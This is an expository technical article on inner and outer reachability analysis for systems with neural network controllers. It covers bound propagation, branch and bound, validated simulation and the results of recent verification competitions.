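# Inner and outer reachability for systems with neural network controllers

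## Closed loops, reachable sets and the two kinds of bound

A neural network controller is a trained network that steers a physical system. It takes in measurements such as speed and distance and puts out a command such as an acceleration. Engineers can simulate such a system many times, but each simulation covers only one starting state and one course of events out of infinitely many. Reachability analysis considers all of them at once, to find which states the system can reach from a set of starting states and whether these include a collision or some other forbidden condition. The exact set of reachable states can almost never be computed, so the methods bound it, either with a set that contains every reachable state or with a set that contains only reachable states.

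### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it by a differential equation,

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

The state x is a list of numbers, u is the control input, and w is the disturbance, an outside influence on the plant of which engineers know only the bounds. The controller is a feedforward network h, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. Common activations are the ReLU, max(0, x), and smooth S-shaped curves such as tanh and the sigmoid. At each fixed control time t_k, the network takes the state as input and sets u = h(x(t_k)), which holds until t_{k+1}. Plant and network together form the closed loop. Its initial state can be anywhere in a box X₀, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit.

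Adaptive cruise control is a standard example. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) use it in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* as a benchmark in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. One car follows another, and the state consists of the position, speed v and acceleration a of each. For both cars the acceleration obeys a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. The lead car suddenly brakes with c = −2. In the following car, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets c every 0.1 seconds from the car's speed, the distance, the relative speed, the set speed of 30 and the desired time gap. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 metres with a speed between 30 and 30.2. For five seconds, or fifty control steps, the distance must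 stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. At the start, the required distance is a little over 52 metres and the actual distance is between 79 and 100. The benchmark has no disturbance, but a gusting headwind would enter the equations as w.

### Reachable sets and why they need bounds

Write φ(t; x₀, w) for the state at time t of the run that starts in x₀ under the disturbance w. The reachable set at time t collects these states over all allowed starts and disturbances:

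R(t) = { φ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, w ∈ W }.

The reachable tube is the union of these sets over all times up to t. A safety requirement like the one for the two cars applies to the whole tube.

Computing R exactly is hard even without a network. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, point out that it is possible only in rare special cases, which do not include linear plants in general. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that a ReLU network can make the problem unsolvable on its own. In their proof, the next state is the network's output, unchanged by the plant. The network simulates a counter machine, a simple computer with a program and two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Its three inputs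 are the current program line and the two counters, and its three outputs are their values one instruction later. Feeding the output back in runs the program, so deciding whether the loop ever reaches the "stop" line is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs. Six hidden layers and a single starting state are enough.

The theorem applies to loops that run without a time limit. Over a fixed number of steps, with a ReLU network and a piecewise linear plant, R is a finite union of polyhedra, and the computation terminates in principle. In practice it may be too large to carry out, because each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations. For nonlinear differential equations, exact computation is usually impossible even in principle, because their solutions have no formula.

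Hence the two bounds. An outer approximation O is a set that contains all of R and possibly more. An inner approximation I is a set in which every state is truly reachable, though it may miss some. Together,

I ⊆ R ⊆ O.

The function x² − x on the interval [2, 3] illustrates all three sets in one dimension. Its true set of values is [2, 6]. Bounding x² by [4, 9] and x by [2, 3], then subtracting the worst cases, gives the outer approximation [1, 7]. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, obtain the inner approximation [2.25, 5.25] with a method based on the mean-value theorem. The slack of an approximation is its distance from the true set, which at the upper end is 1 for the outer approximation and 0.75 for the inner. The gap is the difference between the two approximations, here 1.75 at the upper end, and is all that can be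 computed from them when the true set is unknown.

The method behind that inner approximation dates from 2017, when Goubault and Putot first derived inner approximations of reachable sets from outer ones. Their 2019 paper added robustness to disturbances and inputs that vary over time, and worked out which safety and goal properties the two bounds can prove or refute. Most earlier work had computed only outer approximations, and when one of those fails to prove a property, the engineer cannot tell a false alarm from a real defect. Goubault and Putot called inner approximations "still very little explored" as a way to settle the matter. Their systems, which included a quadrotor model with 14 state variables, had conventional controllers. Computing the outer approximation alone took 6.3 seconds, and computing both took 996. They refined the method in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating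 AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) and extended it in 2022 to neural controllers with smooth activations. *RINO* describes the resulting tool as the first to give inner approximations for such loops. Inner approximation is still not general practice. All four tools in the 2026 competition compute outer approximations and look for violations by simulation.

### Three verdicts

Let L be the set of unsafe states. If the outer set O misses L at every time up to the horizon, every run is safe, since O contains every state that a run can be in. If the inner set I intersects L at some time, the system is unsafe, since some run reaches each state in I. If O intersects L at some time but I never does, the analysis is undecided. The competition's result tables call these outcomes verified, falsified and unknown. All four tools verified the cruise controller in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, but the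 fastest, immrax, analysed a variant in which the network acts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

An undecided result can occur whether the system is safe or unsafe. Suppose values of x² − x above 6.5 are unsafe. The function never exceeds 6, so the system is safe, but the result is undecided because the outer approximation reaches 7 and the inner one stops at 5.25. If the limit is 5.5 instead, the system is unsafe, but the same two intervals still give an undecided result. How much can be inferred from the size of the gap in such a case is best judged at the end of the analysis, once the sources of slack are known.

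Requirements to reach a goal work the same way, except that containment replaces avoidance. One has to specify whether all runs or only some must reach the goal.

| Requirement at time t | Proved if | Disproved if |
|---|---|---|
| No run is in the unsafe set L | O misses L | I meets L |
| Every run is in the goal G | O lies inside G | some state of I lies outside G |
| Some run is in the goal G | I meets G | O misses G |

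The competition's navigation benchmark has an "every run" goal, which requires a robot to be within half a unit of the origin in both directions after exactly six seconds. Other benchmarks require only that the system reach the goal at some moment within a time window. For these, showing that O lies inside G at one instant in the window is still a proof, but finding a state of I outside G at one instant is not a refutation, because that run may have reached the goal earlier or may reach it later. A refutation needs a run that stays outside G for the whole window. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backward from a given target, computing inner and outer bounds on the set of starting states that lead to it.

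For linear plants without a network, Wetzlinger and colleagues automated the verdicts. They compute the outer set O with a guaranteed maximum distance ε from the reachable set R, shrink O by ε to get the inner set I, check both against the goal and forbidden sets, and repeat with a smaller ε while the result is undecided. This is possible because they know the slack, and the gap between two sets is less informative when their slack is unknown.

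### Single variables and joint sets

The projection of a set onto a variable is the range of that variable on its own. The joint set of several variables is the set of combinations of values they can take together. If two variables equal the same unknown number between 0 and 1, each projection is [0, 1], but the joint set is the diagonal of the unit square, so the corner (0, 1) is unreachable.

The distinction affects the two bounds differently. For cruise control with a narrower starting box, Goubault and Putot computed the following ranges after five seconds:

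| Variable | Outer projection | Inner projection |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's position | [229.05, 230.29] | [229.05, 230.29] |
| Follower's position | [159.88, 161.02] | [160.03, 160.87] |
| Follower's speed | [29.893, 30.006] | empty |

The outer projections alone imply that the distance is at least 68.0 metres and the required distance is at most about 52.0, so the follower is safe at that instant. This reasoning is sound because the box spanned by the outer projections contains the joint set. Inner projections cannot be combined this way. Some run puts the lead car at 229.05 and some run puts the follower at 160.87, but these may be different runs, so the projections do not prove that a distance of 68.18 metres is reachable. An inner projection can therefore prove that a limit on one variable, such as a maximum speed, is violated. Proving that a distance limit is violated requires a joint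 inner set, which is harder to obtain. Goubault and Putot note that their joint inner set can be empty even where the inner projections are not. In one of their benchmarks, the reachable pairs shrink almost to a curve, which leaves hardly any room for a two-dimensional set inside.

### Reaching a state whatever the disturbance

Under the definition of R(t), a state counts as reached if at least one allowed disturbance leads to it. Robust reachability is stricter. A state z is robustly reachable if for every disturbance w in W there is a start x₀ in X₀ with φ(t; x₀, w) = z. Goubault and Putot give an example in which the final state is the product of a start between 1 and 3 and a disturbance between 3 and 5. The ordinary reachable set is [3, 15]. The system can reach [3, 9] with disturbance 3 and [5, 15] with disturbance 5, and only the values in [5, 9] are reachable under every disturbance.

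The start may depend on the disturbance. The value 6, for example, comes from the start 2 when the disturbance is 3 and from the start 1.2 when it is 5. A robust violation therefore shows that every disturbance within the bounds makes some start in the box unsafe, though not necessarily the same start each time. This is much stronger than a violation under one particular disturbance. The robust set cannot be used to prove safety, because it can omit reachable values. In the same example, its outer approximation is [4, 12], but 13 is also reachable.

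### How the sets are represented, and why they grow

The simplest representation is the box, propagated by interval arithmetic. Sums and differences take the worst case: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. This is fast, but it treats all quantities as independent, which can make the bounds too loose. Goubault and Putot's lecture notes, *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, give a small example with inputs x₁ in [0.7, 1.3] and x₂ in [−0.3, 0.3]. The hidden layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies the ReLU, and the outputs are the sum and the difference of the two results. Both hidden neurons have range [0.4, 1.6], so the ReLU changes nothing and the outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, with ranges [1.4, 2.6] and [−0.6, 0.6]. The first output is therefore always larger. Interval arithmetic cannot show this, because it treats the two hidden values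 as independent and gives the overlapping output ranges [0.8, 3.2] and [−1.2, 1.2].

A zonotope avoids this particular loss. It is a centre plus a sum of line segments,

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h : each β_i ∈ [−1, 1] },

where the vectors g_i are its generators. Variables that share a β stay linked. In the example x₁ = 1 + 0.3β₁ and x₂ = 0.3β₂, and following the symbols through the network gives the outputs 2 + 0.6β₁ and 0.6β₂, which is exact. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix never loses anything, since one only has to multiply the centre and the generators.

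Curved and kinked functions do cause a loss of precision. A linear relaxation bounds such a function on an interval with one straight line above it and another below it. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [−2, 1], the lines y = x/3 and y = x/3 + 2/3 enclose the graph. The zonotope gains one generator to cover the whole strip between these lines, so it now contains negative outputs, which no ReLU produces.

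These losses compound over time. In the basic loop for a nonlinear system, as given in *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026), the program multiplies the current zonotope by a matrix that approximates the dynamics nearby, adds a small set to cover the approximation error, and repeats. Each addition brings new generators, so the program must regularly replace some of them with an enclosing box to keep the computation manageable. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step. The square never changes size, but an upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the program continues from that box and encloses the result in a new box at each step, the box is twice the original width after two steps and 32 times after ten, a growth known as the wrapping effect.

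In a closed loop, the enlarged set also goes back into the network and loosens the network's bounds. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) counters this growth by splitting the uncertain region into small pieces, bounding each one and taking the union. Sasaki and colleagues give an example of the growth without a remedy. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated runs look stable, but the outer approximation from the tool CORA explodes and the result is "unknown".

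Inner approximations tend to fail in the opposite direction, by shrinking. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) treats systems with time delays and no neural network. Its inner set has become small by time 1.4, and at time 5 the method produces an outer set but no inner one. Over a long horizon, the gap between the inner and outer sets can therefore widen from both sides while the true reachable set stays about the same size.

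## Bounding the output range of the network from both sides

The network h, considered without the plant, takes inputs from a box X, for example all combinations of speed and distance that the cruise controller may receive at one control step. The task is to find which commands the network can output. An inner approximation can start from outputs computed for particular inputs in X.

### The intermediate-value argument

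*Inner approximated reachability analysis* (2014) describes a tight inner approximation of a function's range as a problem "way beyond obtaining outer approximations". For a network with a single output, much of that problem is easy. Let p and q be two inputs in X with h(p) = a and h(q) = b, where a < b. Since X is a box, it contains the whole straight line from p to q. Along this line the output is

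g(s) = h(p + s(q − p)),

which changes continuously from a at s = 0 to b at s = 1. By the intermediate value theorem it takes every value in between. The interval [a, b] is therefore an inner approximation of the output range, and two evaluations of the network are enough to prove it.

The argument holds only if h is continuous and X is connected. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations are continuous. If X consists of two separate boxes, each box has its own inner interval, and the values between the two intervals may be unreachable.

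The interval is always valid but may be narrow, since its width depends on the choice of p and q. Engineers therefore search X for inputs with extreme outputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one entrant, SobolBox, that relies on such a search alone. It spreads sample points evenly over the box, then improves the extreme ones with a local optimiser. Gradient search starts from a random input, uses the derivative of the output with respect to the input to step towards a larger output, and moves the point back into the box if it has left. It repeats this from many starting points.

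A computer evaluates h in floating-point arithmetic, so the computed value of h(p) is slightly off, and the competition's organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A rigorous inner bound requires computing short intervals around h(p) and h(q) and keeping only the values between the upper end of the first and the lower end of the second. Outer bounds must be rounded outward instead. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a tool that rounds every operation in the most pessimistic direction, though users can switch this off for speed.

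### A network with two neurons

The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x in [−1, 1],

is small enough to bound by hand. The output stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so the true range is [0, 0.5]. At the two ends of the input interval, y(−1) = 0 and y(1) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The inner interval from these two evaluations is [0, 0.5], which is already exact.

The outer bounds are looser. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). Interval arithmetic gives a in [0, 1] and b in [0, 0.5], so y is in [−0.5, 1]. An output of 1 would require a = 1 and b = 0, but a = 1 only at x = 1, where b = 0.5.

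The triangle relaxation keeps both neurons tied to x. For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive, it admits every output v in the triangle

max(0, z) ≤ v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here this means a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x + 1)/4. For a given x, the largest admissible y is (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5), which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5. The smallest is max(0, x) − (x + 1)/4, which reaches its minimum of −0.25 at x = 0. The outer interval is now [−0.25, 0.75].

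In a large network, optimising over all the triangles at once is slow. CROWN and its successors use back-substitution instead. Each ReLU gets a single upper line and a single lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The program starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces each neuron by its upper line where the neuron enters with a positive weight, and by its lower line where the weight is negative. What remains is a linear function of the input, and the maximum of a linear function over a box is always at a corner. In the example, this gives

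y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the upper bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the upper bound is 0.75, as good as the triangle relaxation. A slope of 0.25 gives a lower bound of −0.25, which also matches the triangle relaxation. DeepPoly, a related method described in the lecture notes by Goubault and Putot, allows only slopes of 0 and 1, and neither improves on [−0.5, 1] here. The tool α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent.

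We now split the input at 0. On [−1, 0] both neurons are inactive and y = 0. On [0, 1] neuron a is active, so a = x exactly, and the triangle relaxation of b gives b ≤ x/2. Hence y ≥ x/2 ≥ 0, and y ≤ x − max(0, x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5. Together the two halves give the true range, [0, 0.5], even though the relaxation of b is still loose on [0, 1].

| Method | Interval for y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic (outer) | [−0.5, 1] |
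| Zonotope with parallel lines (outer) | [−0.5, 0.875] |
| Triangle, or back-substitution with the best slopes (outer) | [−0.25, 0.75] |
| Triangle after a split at 0 (outer) | [0, 0.5] |
| Evaluation at −1 and 1 (inner) | [0, 0.5] |

The same split does not tighten the interval arithmetic bound, which is still [−0.5, 1] on [0, 1]. To the right of 0.5, an input piece of width w gives the bound [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w], so a slack of 0.01 requires about 50 pieces on [0.5, 1] alone.

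In this example the gap comes entirely from the outer bound, but doubling one weight makes the inner approximation loose. The output of y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Evaluating at −1 and 1 now gives 0 both times, so the inner approximation is the single value 0, although the true range is still [0, 0.5]. A gradient search that starts between 0 and 1 reaches the peak, but one that starts at a negative x stays there because the slope is zero.

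### Closing the gap with branch and bound

Branch and bound makes the splitting systematic. To find the maximum of y, the program stores the largest output attained so far, m, and a certified upper bound for every piece of the input box. Let M be the largest of these bounds. The true maximum lies between m and M, and each round narrows the distance:

1. Take the piece with the largest bound and split it.
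2. Compute a new relaxation on each half.
3. Evaluate the network at a few points in each half, and raise m if one of them gives a larger output.
4. Discard every piece whose bound is no larger than m.

In the two-neuron example, m starts at 0.5 and M at 0.75. After the split at 0, the left half has an upper bound of 0 and is discarded, the right half has an upper bound of 0.5, and the search ends with m = M. A verifier that only checks a limit can often stop earlier. If y must not exceed 0.4, the evaluation at x = 1 refutes the property before any split. If the limit is 0.6, one split proves the property.

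The program can split neurons instead of inputs. One branch assumes a given ReLU is active, the other assumes it is inactive, and both treat it exactly. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as with most controllers, but the number of small boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) leaves the same search to a general-purpose solver. It is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output v, one adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and the constraints

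v ≥ z, v ≥ 0, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ), v ≤ uδ.

These constraints force v = z when δ = 1 and v = 0 when δ = 0, so the encoding is exact. If the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation, with upper bound v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on the δ variables, keeping track of the best attained value and the best certified bound. Goubault and Putot write the encoding with one large constant in place of l and u and note that bounds on the variables can refine it. An oversized constant makes the initial relaxation looser than the triangle. α,β-CROWN therefore first computes tight l and u by back-substitution, and uses MILP only for smaller networks. Tanh and sigmoid have no exact encoding of this kind, so branch and bound can make the gap between the attained value and the certified bound arbitrarily small but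 may never close it.

### The worst case and what verifiers achieve

Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP. The reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Give each true-or-false variable an input x_i in [0, 1]. For a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", add the neuron

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. For each variable add the term x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1), which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the output be minus the sum of all these terms. It never exceeds 0, and it reaches 0 exactly if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Whoever can compute the maximum can therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the classic NP-complete problem.

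Both bounds are poor on such a network. Random samples almost never land on inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, so the attained values stay below 0. The triangle relaxation gives the bound 0 for every formula with three literals per clause, satisfiable or not, because it allows every x_i to be 0.5. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of this type, with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas of up to 100 variables. Because the correct answers are known, the benchmark also exposes bugs in the verifiers.

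Networks used in practice are often easier to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that replaces a lookup table of about two gigabytes for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. When researchers first verified its safety properties, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances.

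In the 2025 regular track, seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks, but only α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT entered all 16. The verdicts "proved" and "violated" correspond to "verified" and "falsified" for closed loops.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 |
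| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN has won the verification competition VNN-COMP every year since 2021. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues present its latest addition in *Clip-and-Verify*. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input box that need no further search. They report that this more than halves the running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller. The seventh VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

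Unlike the other tools in the table, SobolBox reports a property as proved when its samples and local searches find no violation, so it uses an inner approximation as if it were an outer one. In a second evaluation, the organisers also accepted counterexamples that miss a violation by at most one millionth. SobolBox's wrong verdicts then rose from 55 to 437, because 382 of its "proved" instances now counted as violated. The additional counterexamples barely reach the limit, and sampling easily misses such inputs.

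### Several outputs, and controllers that pick an action

The intermediate-value argument fails for several outputs taken together. Let the two neurons from the example feed two outputs,

y₁ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from −1 to 1, the pair (y₁, y₂) moves in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (0.5, 0.5). Each output has the range [0, 0.5], but the pair covers only two sides of the square [0, 0.5]², which have no area. Points on the straight line between two attained pairs can also be unreachable. For example, the network attains (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) but not their midpoint (0.25, 0.25).

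Outer bounds are easier to combine than inner bounds. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) choose a list of directions, compute a certified upper bound on the output in each direction, and intersect the resulting half-spaces to get a polytope that contains the joint output set. Their bounds come from quadratic instead of linear constraints on each activation. For tanh, they fit candidate constraints to sample points and then prove algebraically that each one holds on the whole interval. Any single direction is a scalar problem, so evaluating the network at two inputs still gives a valid inner interval for a quantity like y₁ − y₂.

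A controller that picks an action from a list raises a different difficulty, because its choice does not vary continuously with the input. Each ACAS Xu network has five outputs, the scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Even if one input leads to "strong left" and another to "strong right", there may be no input that leads to an advisory in between.

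The argument still applies to each score and to the difference between two scores. For example, one of the standard properties limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1500 when the intruder is distant and much slower, and a single output above 1500 refutes it. If the difference between two scores changes sign over the box, the scores are equal somewhere in it, but a third advisory may have the lowest score there. For the choice of advisory, the inner approximation is the list of advisories that some evaluated input has produced. Removing an advisory from the outer approximation requires certifying that every input in the box gives some other advisory a lower score.

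### Joint inner sets from the boundary of the input

Goldsztejn and Jaulin (2010), in *Inner Approximation of the Range of Vector-Valued Functions*, found a replacement for the intermediate value theorem that works for smooth functions with as many outputs as inputs. It uses the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A box Y of output values lies entirely inside the image of X if

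- no point on the boundary of X maps into Y,
- no interior point where the Jacobian has determinant zero maps into Y, and
- at least one input maps into Y.

If the determinant is not zero at an interior point of X, the function maps a small neighbourhood of that point onto a neighbourhood of its output, so the output cannot lie on the edge of the image. Every edge point must therefore be the output of a boundary point of X or of a point where the determinant is zero. Y contains no such outputs, so it contains no edge points. Since one point of Y is in the image, and a path within Y to a point outside the image would have to cross the edge, all of Y is in the image.

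Checking the conditions requires only outer enclosures of the images of the boundary and of the zero-determinant points, plus one evaluation of the function. It does not require an initial inner approximation. Goldsztejn and Jaulin turn a simplified test into an algorithm. It splits X into small boxes, encloses the image of each one, and checks whether the enclosure lies inside the image of a somewhat larger input box. The enclosures that pass form the inner approximation, and all the enclosures together form the outer one.

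The simplified test requires a Jacobian whose diagonal dominates, which the paper obtains by a change of coordinates. Its example is the linear map (x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁) on the square [−2, 2]². The image contains the square [−ε, ε]² for every ε up to 2, but without the change of coordinates the test fails for all of these squares. Multiplying the map by the inverse of its matrix makes the test succeed for every ε below 2.

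The same theorem applies to a network with more inputs than outputs if we fix the surplus inputs at some value in the box. This gives a smaller but still valid inner approximation. With fewer inputs than outputs, as in the example with the two sides of a square, the image has no interior, so no box fits inside it.

In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied when the boundary of a network's output set comes only from the boundary of its input set, so that the interior needs no checking. One of their two sufficient conditions is that the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. They test for this by computing an interval for the determinant of the Jacobian and checking that it excludes zero. Two distant inputs could still have the same output after passing this test, but no interior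 point can map to the boundary of the output set, which is all the boundary argument needs.

The other condition is that the network is an open map, meaning it sends open sets to open sets. This holds if no layer is wider than the one before it, all weight matrices have full rank, and the activations are continuous and strictly increasing.

Liang and colleagues use these results to tighten outer bounds. For a network with two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs, verification with interval arithmetic took 10,000 pieces when it used the full input square, but only 400 when it used just the boundary. In a second network with seven tanh neurons, some of the output boundary came from the interior of the input set. For that network, the determinant test succeeded on 31,473 of 40,000 small boxes, and 9,071 boxes still needed analysis, including those along the boundary. The results also give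 inner bounds. Suppose a network meets either condition and small boxes cover the image of the input boundary. Then any connected region outside the boxes is either entirely reachable or entirely unreachable, so finding one reachable output in it proves that the whole region is reachable.

Many controllers do not meet these conditions. The determinant test requires derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. ReLU is also not strictly increasing. In the two-neuron example, it maps the whole interval [−1, 0] to 0. The cruise controller widens from five inputs to layers of 20 neurons, so as a whole it fails the open-map test with any activation. For smooth networks, the determinant test relies on an interval estimate that *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022), the earlier paper on the method, describes as coarse. A coarse estimate may include zero even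 where the true determinant is never zero.

An inner approximation can also miss reachable states where the image overlaps itself. If a function bends a strip into a ring whose two ends overlap, the image of each end runs through the interior of the ring, and a boundary method leaves out a band of reachable states around that curve. Godard, Jaulin and Massé, in *Boundary approach to characterize the inner and outer approximation of the image*, call such curves "fake boundaries" and detect and remove them with chains of boxes. In *Inner and outer approximation of the image of a set*, they cover the boundary's image with parallelepipeds, slanted boxes that can follow a curve more closely than upright ones. Goubault and Putot derive joint inner sets from mean-value theorems, which avoids the search over small boxes.

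## Validated simulation and global search in the closed loop

Evaluating a network on its own gives one reachable output. In the closed loop, the counterpart is a run, which starts from a state in X₀ and follows the plant and the network under a chosen disturbance up to time t. The final state is reachable by definition, so it is a one-point inner approximation of the reachable set at time t. If the run enters the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. But computing a run requires solving a differential equation, and a computer can solve most differential equations only approximately.

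### Why a simulated violation is not a proof

A simulator advances the state in small steps. The simplest rule, Euler's method, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step of length s:

x(t + s) ≈ x(t) + s·x′(t).

For x′ = −x with x(0) = 1, one Euler step to time 0.1 gives 0.9, while the true value is e^(−0.1), about 0.9048. If any value below 0.902 at that time is unsafe, the Euler step shows a violation that doesn't occur. Shorter steps and more accurate integration rules reduce the error but don't remove it, and rounding adds a little at every operation. In a closed loop, the network then receives a slightly wrong state and outputs a slightly wrong command. If the controller picks an action from a list, a tiny error can change which action it picks, and therefore the rest of the run.

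Such errors occur in practice. The ARCH workshop, which hosts the competition on neural controllers, also runs one for tools that look for violations by simulation alone. In 2021 that competition's organisers began to rerun the reported violations with an independent checker (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*). Numerical differences were so common that they had to accept near misses within a tolerance. Even so, the checker confirmed none of the 50 violations that one tool reported for an engine's fuel controller. The discrepancy averaged about 0.015, compared with the requirement's limit of 0.007. The organisers did not find the cause, but noted that the engine's equations are hard to integrate accurately.

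*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. A tool found violations with the throttle just under this limit, but the export to a text file rounded the value to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected the input as forbidden.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. For example, one competition benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, and the condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds. In 2021 the tool Breach found a violation in 48 of 50 trials, with at most 300 simulations per trial. Breach did not enter in 2026, and none of the entrants that tried the condenser found a violation, although the general limit had risen to 1,500 simulations.

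### Enclosing a single run

Validated simulation replaces each approximate number by an interval that is certain to contain the exact one. Over one step, Taylor's theorem gives

x(s) = x(0) + s·x′(0) + (s²/2)·x″(τ)

for some unknown time τ within the step. In the example x″ = x, and x stays between 0.9 and 1 during the step, because it starts at 1 and falls at a rate of at most 1. The last term is therefore between 0.0045 and 0.005, and x(0.1) lies in [0.9045, 0.905]. This whole interval is above 0.902, so the violation in the Euler simulation was spurious. Had the limit been 0.906, the whole interval would be unsafe and the violation proved. A limit of 0.9047 cuts through the interval, and one would have to repeat the step with more terms or a shorter s.

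This does not require a separate program. An ordinary reachability tool can start from a single point instead of a box, and its outer approximation O then encloses one run. If O lies entirely inside the unsafe set L at some time, this proves the violation. The enclosure usually stays narrow because the main sources of looseness are small when the set is small. Over a tiny input range, nearly every ReLU is either active or inactive throughout, so the tool rarely needs a relaxation, and the wrapping effect is very small at first.

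JuliaReach's *Airplane*, from the documentation of one of the competing tools, works through an example. The model has 12 state variables, and a network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 neurons sets three forces and three moments every 0.1 seconds. Three speeds and three angles can start anywhere between 0 and 1. To look for a violation, the program sets all six to 1. It bounds the network with zonotopes and the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error. It then encloses each piece of the result in a box and checks whether the box is disjoint from the safe region, which limits the sideways position to ±0.5. The box covering the times from 0.36 to 0.40 is disjoint from it, so the airplane is outside the safe region throughout that period. The analysis took 0.92 seconds.

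### The 2026 competition on neural controllers

The four entrants in the 2026 competition were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, and all ran on the same server. There were 12 benchmarks, several with variants, for a total of 23 instances. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

Three of the tools combine outer approximations with a search for violations. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA encloses that run to confirm the violation. Otherwise, it tries to prove the requirement for the whole starting box. JuliaReach encloses the run from a chosen starting point, such as the corner where every variable has its highest value. CROWN-Reach's falsifier samples starting states and reports a violating simulation without enclosing it. For proofs, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models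 of the plant and splits the starting box into pieces that it analyses in parallel.

Sasaki and colleagues list these verdicts:

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

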